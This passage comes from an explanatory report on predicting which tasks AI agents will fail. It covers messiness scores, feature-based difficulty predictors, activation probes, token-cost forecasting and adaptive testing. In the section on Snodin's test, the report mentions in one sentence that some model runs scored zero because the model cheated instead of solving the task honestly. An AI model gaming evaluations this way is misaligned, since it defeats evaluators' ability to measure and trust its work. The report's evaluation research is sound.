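Agents did worse on messier tasks than human completion time predicted. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered average success by roughly 8.1%, and the score explained about a quarter of the variation in success that completion time left unexplained. Completion time alone is therefore probably not enough to predict which tasks agents will fail, even among METR's own tasks.

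Those tasks are also fairly tidy. Their average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extrapolating the measured effect of messiness to scores that high would be risky, but a time horizon measured on tidy tasks probably overstates how well agents would do on messy work of the same length.

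The effect of messiness may be exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues picked factors that they expected to cause problems for the models of the time, so the messiness score may work less well for later ones. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, which makes it harder to separate the effects of messiness and length. People also disagree about what counts as messy. Rein told AXRP that one colleague would call none of METR's tasks messy, because an automatic test decides whether each attempt succeeds.

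Progress was similar on tidy and messy tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness helped to rank tasks by difficulty, but agents kept improving on the messy ones.

### Snodin's test of 25 features

In 2026, Ben Snodin looked for other features that might explain why some tasks are harder for agents than human completion time predicts. He used METR's software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and left out the very short ones, which recent models nearly always solve.

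He ran GPT-5.4 in each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 features. Most ratings were yes or no. The table lists the features closest to novelty, decomposition depth and dependency structure.

| Feature | The rating is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The task needs no ideas beyond those online or in the material provided |
| Novelty | The agent can solve it by combining approaches it already knows how to carry out |
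| Novelty | It resembles tasks that frontier models probably trained on |
| Decomposition | It splits into subtasks that each take an expert under 5% of the total time |
| Dependency structure | A team could finish it in under 10% of the time one expert needs |
| Dependency structure | Experts could take turns, each working for only a tenth of the total time |

Other ratings covered whether the agent could check its score cheaply, undo its mistakes or improve its answer in small steps.

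Snodin then used METR's fitted curves to calculate the residual for each task and model, and averaged each task's residuals across GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. To compare the ratings with these averages, he measured the correlation between them, the difference in average residual between "yes" and "no" tasks, and how often a rating correctly indicated whether a task was harder or easier than expected.

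Before running the full analysis, he had named three features as the most promising. One was whether the task required no new ideas and gave the agent an easy way to estimate its score. Another was whether the agent could improve step by step using known approaches, or whether the solution was obvious from the start. All three had small effects, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what he expected. Among the other features he had chosen in advance, only the use of known approaches was significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of the three measures.

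This is the most direct test so far of whether novelty, decomposition and dependency structure predict failure, and they added almost nothing to predictions based on human completion time. But if unfamiliar ideas or complex dependencies also slow people down, METR's curve already includes that part of their effect. Novelty could therefore still be a useful predictor for an evaluator who has no human times.

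The test could also have missed real effects. METR's two sets of longer tasks contain about 160 tasks in total. With a sample that size and a correction for testing 25 features, the test would probably miss a true correlation of 0.2, which is about the size of the correlation for token entropy. Snodin's confidence intervals were wide enough to allow modest effects in either direction.

He suggested several explanations for the result. One of the most convincing is the narrow range of tasks. Nearly all of METR's tasks are automatically scored software work, and METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces, so few of them can be highly parallel. A feature that hardly varies can't explain much, even if it matters a great deal in other kinds of work.

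The yes-or-no ratings also discard information. A job that a team could finish in 15% of one expert's time gets the same "no" as a job that can't be split up at all. The question about subtasks doesn't cover whether they must happen in order, so it measures the size of the pieces more than depth. GPT-5.4 had to guess what other models had trained on, and it didn't see reference solutions, which might have shown how much new thinking a task required. Snodin checked only some of the ratings and found a few definitions vague.

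Noise in the human times is probably just as important. A threefold error in a task's human time can move a prediction by more than 20 percentage points, and the resulting error becomes part of the residual. Some runs also scored zero because the model cheated, though it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Better ratings alone wouldn't fix either problem.

These explanations have to account for the messiness score, which did predict residuals on many of the same tasks. Unlike the other test, the messiness score adds up 16 factors, so effects too small to detect individually could add up to a detectable one. It also relies on ratings by people, who had chosen the factors with older models' weaknesses in mind. Testing Snodin's four models against the messiness score would help show whether it still predicts residuals or whether newer models have overcome those weaknesses.

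Snodin's last explanation is that no simple pattern exists, because many features matter and interact in complicated ways. He still thinks agents are much better at some software tasks than others, and suspects the main reasons are closeness to training data and the chance to improve in small steps. But the result made him moderately more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe the difference.

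An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how hard such effects can be to predict. They took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of files, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", while the file was named "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the right file more often.

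## How well combined features predict results on untried tasks

Snodin tested his features mostly one at a time, and none of them predicted much. COCOMO II combines 22 ratings with a measure of size, and several research groups have tried something similar for AI. They describe each task with many features and fit a formula that weights each feature.

### From past results to a new task

Ge and colleagues first fit difficulties to past results with item response theory, then look for a linear formula that predicts them from the tasks' features. The method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that make this sum as small as possible:

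Σ (difficulty − w · features − b)² + λ Σ w²

The first term is the squared error, summed over all tasks. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty helps keep the formula from fitting chance patterns, which is probably what went wrong with the linear regression that Menzies and colleagues tested.

As an invented example, suppose the formula turned out to be

difficulty = −2 + 0.3 × atypicality + 0.5 × solution complexity

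with both features rated from 1 to 5. A new task rated 4 for atypicality and 3 for solution complexity would have a predicted difficulty of 0.7, and an agent with an ability of 1.5 would have a 69% chance of solving it. If the solution complexity were 5, the difficulty would be 1.7 and the chance 45%.

Ge and colleagues used two kinds of features, an embedding and a set of ratings. To get the embedding, they gave a language model each task and its reference solution, asked how difficult the task would be for a coding agent, and recorded the model's activations just before it would have answered. For the ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 properties of each task from its description, tests and reference solution, and GPT-5.4 scored three more after exploring the code.

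The table lists all 15 ratings. The last column gives the property each one most resembles.

| Rating | Meaning of the highest score | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Atypicality | Rare or novel pattern | Novelty |
| Similar issue likelihood | Common type of bug with known solutions | Novelty, reversed |
| Domain knowledge required | Obscure or highly specialised knowledge | Novelty, loosely |
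| Logical reasoning required | Deep reasoning about edge cases or system behaviour | Depth, loosely |
| Debugging complexity | Deep investigation to find the cause | Depth, loosely |
| Codebase scope | Implications for the whole system | Dependency |
| Side effect risk | Wide-reaching changes in behaviour | Dependency |
| Fix localisation | Fix confined to one function | Dependency, reversed |
| Solution complexity | Changes to the architecture, or subtle edge cases | Dependency, loosely |
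| Solution hint | Description gives the exact solution | None |
| Error specificity | Description gives the exact error or failure | None |
| Verification difficulty | Very hard to check a solution | None |
| Test edge-case coverage | Tests cover unusual cases thoroughly | None |
| Codebase scale | More than 10,000 files | None |
| Implementation language complexity | Several languages or exotic tools | None |

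No rating counts the steps in a task, so depth is the least well covered of the three properties. Ge and colleagues also collected more direct ratings of dependency, such as how many other components a change would affect and how tightly it must fit the existing code, but left them out of the main set. They picked the 15 ratings in that set by hand from 28 because those 15 were useful on every benchmark. They used one random split of the tasks to choose the ratings and other splits to test the predictor, but all the splits contain the same tasks, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

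### New tasks from a familiar benchmark

The tests covered the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. Terminal-Bench tasks involve working at the command line. In GSO, the agent has to speed up a program until it is at least 95% as fast as an expert's version. Ge and colleagues hid a fifth of a benchmark's tasks at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted how agents did on the hidden tasks.

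The table gives the AUC. The predictor without task features sets an agent's chance of success on every task to its average success rate. The ceiling uses task difficulties fitted to all the results, including those it predicts.

| Benchmark | No task features | Embeddings | Ratings | Both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
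| GSO | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

On SWE-bench Verified, embeddings and ratings together closed 54% of the gap between the predictor without task features and the ceiling. On the other three benchmarks, they closed 30% to 41%. The 15 ratings did about as well as embeddings with thousands of numbers, and a person can read and dispute the ratings.

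Most of these results depend on the reference solution, which a user with a new task doesn't have. Ge and colleagues therefore had the models rate the tasks again with some of the information hidden. Each row of the next table adds one source of information to those in the row above.

| Information used for the ratings | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
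| None | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Existing code | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

With only the description and the existing code, the predictor kept about 60% of its gain on SWE-bench Verified and nearly all of it on Terminal-Bench. On GSO it had no gain to keep, and did slightly worse than the predictor without task features. GSO descriptions give little beyond the name of the function to speed up, and the hard part is finding a faster method. The Terminal-Bench figures may partly reflect human judgement, because the main rating prompt included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard.

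The choice of rater can also affect how well the features predict results. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the main rater, AUC changed by less than 0.02 on three benchmarks but fell from 0.804 to 0.701 on GSO. COCOMO has the same problem when estimators disagree about a program's complexity.

### A benchmark that no agent has tried

For these tests, agents had already attempted most of the benchmark. A designer with an entirely new benchmark has no results to learn from, so the agents' abilities have to come from elsewhere. Few agents appear on more than one benchmark's leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do. Ge and colleagues therefore split an agent's ability in two:

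P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

The split predicts results well when the tasks are familiar. For new pairings of a known model with a known scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, it gave an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a predictor that used only each task's average success rate.

Ge and colleagues then fitted everything on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The simple predictor in this test uses each model's average success rate on those three.

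| New benchmark | Model's average elsewhere | Embeddings | Ratings | Both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| GSO | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The ratings alone gave the best predictions, and adding embeddings made the predictions worse. Some of the numbers in an embedding probably reflect a benchmark's format or subject, which improves predictions for other tasks from that benchmark but worsens them for tasks from different benchmarks. Ge and colleagues describe the results as "a coarse first estimate" that a designer can improve once some agents have attempted the tasks.

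### How AUC can hide poor difficulty estimates

The objection by Krsteski and Meyer that AUC can be high without any information about the tasks follows from a little algebra. Pick one successful and one failed attempt at random. Let a be the ability of the agent that succeeded and d the predicted difficulty of its task, and let a′ and d′ be the same quantities for the failed attempt. The predictor puts the two in the right order if the success has the larger gap between ability and difficulty, so

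AUC = P(a − d > a′ − d′)

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, d and d′ cancel out:

AUC = P(a > a′)

Only the chance that the success came from the stronger agent remains, and this is well above one half because strong agents succeed more often.

Krsteski and Meyer tested how well combined features predict results on untried tasks, using attempts by 497 agents at 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks include programming, web browsing, mathematics, cybersecurity and office work.

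| Predicted difficulty | AUC |
|---|---|
| Real difficulties, shuffled among the tasks | 0.610 |
| Same for every task | 0.715 |
| Average for the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
| Difficulty fitted to the results | 0.937 |

The third predictor uses only the benchmark a task comes from, so it can't rank tasks within a benchmark. It still gets 70% of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

This objection doesn't undermine the main result of Ge and colleagues. Their predictor without task features also treats all tasks alike, and it scores 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the 0.715 here. The rise from 0.718 to 0.841 happened within one benchmark and with the same agents, so it must come from distinguishing between tasks. For the same reason, the objection doesn't undermine their finding that tests and reference solutions add information. But much of the 0.841 comes from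 differences between agents, so it doesn't measure how well the predictor orders tasks.

Their result for new benchmarks is less secure. The simple predictor ranks models by their average success on other benchmarks, which is crude because different models attempted different benchmarks. The full predictor uses fitted abilities that allow for this, so some of its advantage may come from ranking the agents better. In the earlier test on SWE-Bench Pro, the agents' own success rates on that benchmark gave 0.656 without any task features. If the fitted abilities ranked the agents equally well, the difficulty ratings would account for only 0.04 of the rise from 0.571 to 0.696. On GSO, the same reasoning attributes about 0.025 of the 0.106 rise to the ratings. These estimates are pessimistic, and the two tests didn't use exactly the same agents. Predicting the new benchmark with fitted abilities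 and every task treated as equally difficult would show how much the ratings add.

### Ordering tasks within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer built their own predictor and judged it by rank correlation. They first standardized task difficulty within each benchmark, subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, so that predicting which benchmarks are harder does not improve the predictor's score.

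The full model uses 217 numbers per task, including the entropy measures from five language models, how much the five disagree, an embedding of Claude's reasoning about the task, information about the benchmark, and properties of the text such as its structure. None of the features needs a reference solution.

The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.399 when the formula was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when it was trained only on other benchmarks. The table converts these correlations into more practical figures, assuming that difficulties and predictions follow a bell curve. The last column applies to someone who uses the predictor to try to pick the 20 hardest tasks out of 100.

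| Setting | Rank correlation | Pairs of tasks in the right order | Correct picks out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 4 |
| New benchmark | 0.225 | 58% | 6 |
| Familiar benchmark | 0.399 | 64% | 8 |

In a second run, which split the data differently and had somewhat higher correlations, Krsteski and Meyer directly counted the pairs that the predictor ordered correctly. It ordered 68% correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones. This accuracy would help a designer who wants a rough mix of easy and hard tasks, but it is far too low for deciding whether to skip a particular task.

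The correlation also varied widely between new benchmarks. In the second run, it averaged 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.259 between benchmarks, so the predictions were probably useless on some of them.

More flexible models didn't improve predictions on new benchmarks. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but the lowest on new ones (0.130). Linear regression had a correlation of 0.451 on familiar benchmarks and 0.295 on new ones. A random forest can learn rules that hold only within one benchmark more easily than linear regression can.

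The embeddings did much worse here than in the tests by Ge and colleagues. The two kinds of embedding contain different information, since one came from a large model that had read the reference solution and the other from a small model that had read only Claude's reasoning. Krsteski and Meyer had no ratings like the 15 in the first table, so their low correlations don't show that ratings would do equally badly.

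### Rating what a question demands

More general ratings come from research on language models that answer questions without tools. In an early study, *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had GPT-4 rate features of each question's language, such as negation and references to time. The ratings explained 68% to 83% of the variation in difficulty on parts of one exam-style benchmark, but on questions from the American law school admission test, predictions based on them were less accurate than always guessing the average difficulty.

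Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, measured more than the language of the questions. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people.

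The remaining scales are atypicality and volume. Atypicality resembles novelty, since a low score means similar questions probably appeared in the model's training data. Volume measures how much work a question contains. For example, a question with ten simple additions that must all be right is harder than one addition but needs no more mathematical skill. This is the p^n effect, so volume reflects the number of steps but not whether they must come in order. The predictor also uses a nineteenth number, which measures how hard the answer is to guess.

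A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, have demands of 2 and 1 on these scales, while the hard section of an olympiad benchmark has demands of about 4 or 5. From these ratings alone, one could have predicted that the model would do worse on the olympiad questions. It answers 13.3% of them correctly, compared with 90.5% on GSM8K.

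Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 language models to predict its individual answers. Differences between strong and weak models therefore can't raise the AUC, and a predictor based only on a model's average accuracy scores 0.5. The researchers compared the ratings with a language model trained for the purpose and a random forest using simple word embeddings, both of which predict from the question's text.

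| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted results no better than the trained language model. They outperformed it as the questions became less familiar, while the word embeddings fell to slightly worse than guessing. A predictor that uses the text can learn to recognise which benchmark a question comes from, which is useless or harmful on a new benchmark. The repository features in Al-Haque and Johnson's data may have a similar weakness.

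The ratings also benefit from differences between benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 27% of questions correctly on the chemistry benchmark and 99% on one about calculating dates. When a success and a failure come from two such benchmarks, a predictor can order them without any information about the particular questions. The 0.84 therefore probably overstates how well the ratings separate easy and hard questions within one benchmark. This matters less for a new benchmark, because an evaluator also wants to know its overall difficulty.

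The predicted probabilities were also close to the real success rates. They were off by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks. Errors on single benchmarks could be larger than these averages if predictions were too high on some and too low on others, because those errors would cancel out.

A preprint with the same title, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives results for each model. For GPT-4o, AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The other reasoning models also had larger drops than most. Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes: twenty benchmarks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, and few of the questions are hard enough to make the best models fail. A predictor therefore has few of those models'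 failures to learn from. Harder questions would help for a while, but failures will become scarce again as models improve.

Six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 19 numbers. Similarly, COCOMO II lost little accuracy when Menzies and colleagues simplified its ratings.

### Predicting failure from a model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text, may contain information about difficulty that ratings miss. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, recorded activations after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict difficulty from them.

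They tested the method on about 4,000 problems from a maths competition for American secondary school students. Each problem has a human difficulty score, estimated from the students' results with item response theory. The researchers also had each model answer every problem several times and calculated its success rate on each one. The table shows the rank correlations between the probes' predictions and each kind of difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B appears three times, once for each level of reasoning that users can choose.

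| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The activations predicted which problems students find hard much better than which ones the model would fail. Part of the gap may be noise. The human difficulties come from large numbers of students, while the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from five answers per problem. If the model gets most problems right five times out of five, little variation remains to predict. Noise can't explain everything, though, because the probes predicted the model's failures more accurately than the human difficulties did, so difficulty for the model is not the same as difficulty for students.

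As the model reasoned more, the correlation between the difficulty the probe predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 with low reasoning to 0.45 with high. The model wrote longer answers to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. METR's results on GPQA Diamond also suggest that human difficulty predicts the performance of stronger models less well than that of weaker ones.

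More reasoning also made failures harder to predict. Across three sets of maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, based on the most common of five answers, rose from 87% with low reasoning to 92% with high, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 with high reasoning, so the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't use. But non-linear probes didn't help predict success rates.

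Imperfect predictions can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a probe to predict success for each of five model settings, then sent every problem to the setting with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the best setting for about 70% less money. On the 30 problems of a harder 2025 competition, it saved 37%. The stakes per decision are low because a wrong choice means one extra failure or a few wasted cents.

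The method needs access to a model's activations, so only the developers of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra could use it on those models. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works on programming, and they didn't test agents. Agents would be a harder case because, before its first step, an agent has read the task description but not the code, so its activations can't reflect a difficulty that is apparent only from the code.

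### New benchmarks and other companies' projects

All three kinds of feature-based predictor were less accurate on new benchmarks. The correlation for Krsteski and Meyer's full model fell by 44%. The demand ratings lost 27% of their advantage over guessing. The AUC for Ge and colleagues' ratings fell from 0.743 to 0.696 on SWE-Bench Pro, although the change in how they estimated the agents' abilities may explain some of that drop.

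Cost models also did worse on projects their developers didn't know. In Kemerer's test, SLIM's estimates were far too high but in roughly the right order, so refitting a constant could correct much of the error. Refitting a constant wouldn't restore the agent predictors' scores, because AUC within a benchmark and rank correlation depend only on the order of the tasks, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every predicted difficulty.

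The predictors could also be making SLIM's kind of error, which these measures wouldn't detect. On the common scale that Ge and colleagues fitted to all four benchmarks, the average difficulty is −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-Bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO. An agent with an ability of 2 would have a 95% chance of solving an average task from SWE-bench Verified, 83% for SWE-Bench Pro and 29% for GSO. An evaluator who assumed that GSO was about as hard as SWE-bench Verified would expect this agent to solve nearly every GSO task, even if they had ranked the tasks perfectly by difficulty. Lee and colleagues avoid this error by running two agents on the new tasks to set the overall level.

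Cost models may have preserved rank order better because they start from code size. More lines of code mean more work at almost any company, and Kemerer's models were given the actual line counts. The features in agent predictors depend more on context. For example, a large codebase may make a bug harder to find, but it is irrelevant to a maths problem.

Human completion time is the closest available measure of a task's size, and it seems to carry over to new benchmarks better than features of the task's text. Krsteski and Meyer had human times for 1,676 tasks. On benchmarks left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between difficulty and human time averaged 0.46, compared with 0.225 for their text features on new benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

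## What the cost-model record suggests for designing agent evaluations

Cost models assume that the team will finish the project, while a predictor of agent failure estimates whether the agent will finish. When a project needs 30% more work than planned, the company can often pay for the extra work and still get its program. But an agent that comes close to a correct fix usually scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the right file.

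Agent evaluators have two advantages over people who estimate software costs. First, they can run an agent on the same task 20 times and see how much the results vary. A company builds each program once, so it can't easily tell a bad estimate from bad luck. Second, a forecast can't affect an agent that never sees it, but estimates can change how people work. Jørgensen notes in IEEE Software's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* that high estimates can slow a team down, since work tends to fill the time available.

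But agents change much faster than software teams do. COCOMO II's constants from 2000 still worked on NASA projects that ran as late as 2010. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is about a 13-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds rose by the same factor for every task, a task with a 10% chance of success at the start had about a 60% chance at the end. A formula fitted at the start might still have ranked the tasks well, but its predicted pass rates would have been far too low by the end.

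### Predicting token use

The closest counterpart to effort estimation is predicting how many tokens an agent will use, since tokens largely determine what a run costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to forecast their own token use on SWE-bench Verified. Each model could explore the code and run commands, but had to give an estimate instead of attempting the repair.

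The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for the number of tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 would write, so those forecasts explained about 15% of the variation. All eight models forecast too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent over twice as much on forecasting as on doing the task, which is more than the forecasts could save. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on forecasting.

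Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies by chance between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each task, and the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. In extreme cases, it used 30 times as many. Human judgements of difficulty didn't help much in predicting token use. Of the tasks that annotators expected to take over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes.

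Failed runs tend to cost more, so forecasting cost well also requires forecasting success. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. If a successful attempt costs $2, a failed one costs $5, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the average attempt costs $3.20. The average cost per success, including the failed attempts, is $5.33.

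Running a new task once makes the forecast of its cost much more accurate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 12 descriptions of each task and three levels of reasoning effort. Smékal used four tasks to estimate how much more some combinations of description and effort cost than others, then predicted the costs for the fifth. With no run of the fifth task, the median error was 161%. One run, costing 11 cents, cut it to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%.

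The correction works like recalibrating the constant A in COCOMO II, but the result isn't an advance prediction. The model also solved all five tasks in at least 86% of runs, so the results provide little evidence about the cost of failure.

### Recording features before any run

Evaluators should rate a task's features before they know how agents did on it. Cost estimators who know the client's budget tend to produce estimates close to it, usually without noticing. Even calling a project "small and simple" in the request can lower the estimate. Jørgensen reports that researchers have found no reliable way to undo this bias, so the best protection is to keep such information from the estimator.

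Someone who knows that 19 agents failed a task will probably rate it as more complex than someone who doesn't. The same could happen with a language model if its prompt includes pass rates or a difficulty label. This is an inference from cost estimation, and an evaluator could test it by having two groups rate the same tasks and showing the results to only one group.

The record should include the date, the rater, the exact instructions, and whether the rater saw the tests or the reference solution, since users with new tasks will have neither. Writing down beforehand which features they expect to matter, and in which direction, prevents evaluators from searching dozens of features afterwards and reporting the few that happened to fit.

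Human completion time probably isn't enough to explain why agents fail, so evaluators could also record other attributes of each task. Besides the features discussed so far, these could include the hourly pay of the person needed, what a client would pay for the result, and the combined cost of human and AI labour. For example, if an expert works for three hours at $80 an hour and uses $15 worth of AI, the combined cost is $255.

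Combined cost is easier to measure than unaided human time on long tasks, because few people want to spend weeks programming without AI. It can also cover work that several people share. But the same task gets cheaper as AI improves, so a cost from 2026 isn't comparable with one from 2027. Evaluators could keep a separate set of tasks and costs for each period.

A longer list of attributes is harder to interpret. Most people can picture a two-hour task and judge whether a benchmark has too few of them, but hardly anyone can picture a task described by eight numbers or say how common such tasks are in real work. More attributes also make a formula more likely to fit noise. A sensible compromise is to record many attributes but predict from a few, and to add another to the formula only if it improves predictions on tasks the formula wasn't fitted to.

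### Refitting for each new agent

Jørgensen recommends simple cost models built from a company's own projects, and the results on transfer between benchmarks suggest the same for agents. Al-Haque and Johnson cite earlier work on predicting software defects, in which models fitted to individual developers did much better than a single model for all developers. They propose a separate difficulty profile for each agent.

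A full refit takes a lot of data, but it may not be necessary. Task difficulty rankings are fairly stable between agents, so an evaluator can often keep the old difficulties and estimate only the new agent's ability. This requires results on some of the tasks, which adaptive testing can choose.

Adaptive testing starts with a guess at the agent's ability, runs the most informative task, updates the guess and repeats. In the simplest item response model, the information from a task is

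information = p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so a task the agent has an even chance of solving is almost three times as informative as one it will probably solve.

Ge and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents. Each agent's model and scaffold had appeared in other agents, so they could guess its ability before any runs by adding the model's ability to the scaffold's. This guess was wrong by an average of 0.79. An error of that size turns a true 50% chance of success into a prediction of 31% or 69%. Random task selection without a good first guess needed about 10 tasks to become as accurate, and by about 40 tasks the methods gave similar results.

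An evaluator who can run 40 tasks, only 8% of the full set, therefore gains little from choosing them adaptively, at least for estimating overall ability on this benchmark. The first guess is also unavailable when the model or scaffold is completely new, which is when an evaluator would most want it.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a more routine case, with 574 runs of a data-analysis agent that its developers kept changing. Each run used a benchmark of 519 questions and took about three hours. They fitted their methods to the first 287 runs and tested them on the later ones. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

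| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set covering all difficulties | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability per agent | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities per agent | 1.97 | 1.03 |

She and Lin built the fixed set by sorting the questions by difficulty, dividing them into equal groups and taking the middle question from each. Adaptive testing with several abilities was more accurate, but they chose the fixed set for actual use because it was simpler to operate. It also worked for five other families of agents without refitting.

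Reusing old results for questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed was less accurate than random selection, even when the agent still answered 69% of the questions. When an agent changes, it can start to pass questions it used to fail, and reused results don't show that improvement.

Adaptive testing has two further problems. First, the chosen tasks don't represent the benchmark, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out. An agent that attempts only tasks near its own level will pass about half of them whether it is weak or strong, so the evaluator has to calculate the full score from the agent's estimated ability. Second, the method usually needs known task difficulties. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites work that reduced the number of test items by up to 90%, but notes that a new benchmark may have no known difficulties. The evaluator could start with difficulties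 predicted from task features and replace them as results come in.

### Baselines, error ranges and difficulty bands

A prediction method is useful only if it is more accurate than simpler methods. Uncalibrated COCOMO was not on Kemerer's projects. For agents, an evaluator could compare a predictor with the agent's average pass rate, the benchmark's average, and a formula that uses only human completion time.

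Predictors that use data from a run in progress also need a baseline. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) argues that such predictors may partly be detecting which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another. A predictor that scores attempts only by which task they belong to has an AUC of 0.90 across both tasks but 0.5 within each, so it can't help decide which attempts at a given task to stop. Evaluators can detect this problem by comparing the predictor with one that uses only the task description, and by testing it on several runs of the same task.

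Forecasts of a score or a cost also need a range. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so Jørgensen recommends basing them on the errors of past estimates. If 18 of an evaluator's 20 past forecasts of benchmark scores were within 12 points of the result, 12 points either way is a reasonable first attempt at a 90% range. Smékal's results give a similar rule for costs. After one run of a new task, a budget of 1.9 times the predicted cost was enough for 90% of the other combinations of description and effort. Ten runs lowered the multiplier only to 1.7. Both rules may fail on tasks or agents unlike those that produced the errors.

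Al-Haque and Johnson suggest reporting separate pass rates for four difficulty bands. Suppose an agent passes 80%, 70%, 45% and 5% of tasks in the four bands, from easiest to hardest, for an average of 50%. One update raises the easiest band to 100%, and another raises the hardest to 25%. Both raise the average to 55%, but only the second lets the agent do work it could rarely do before. A user with a hard task would want to know which update the developer made.

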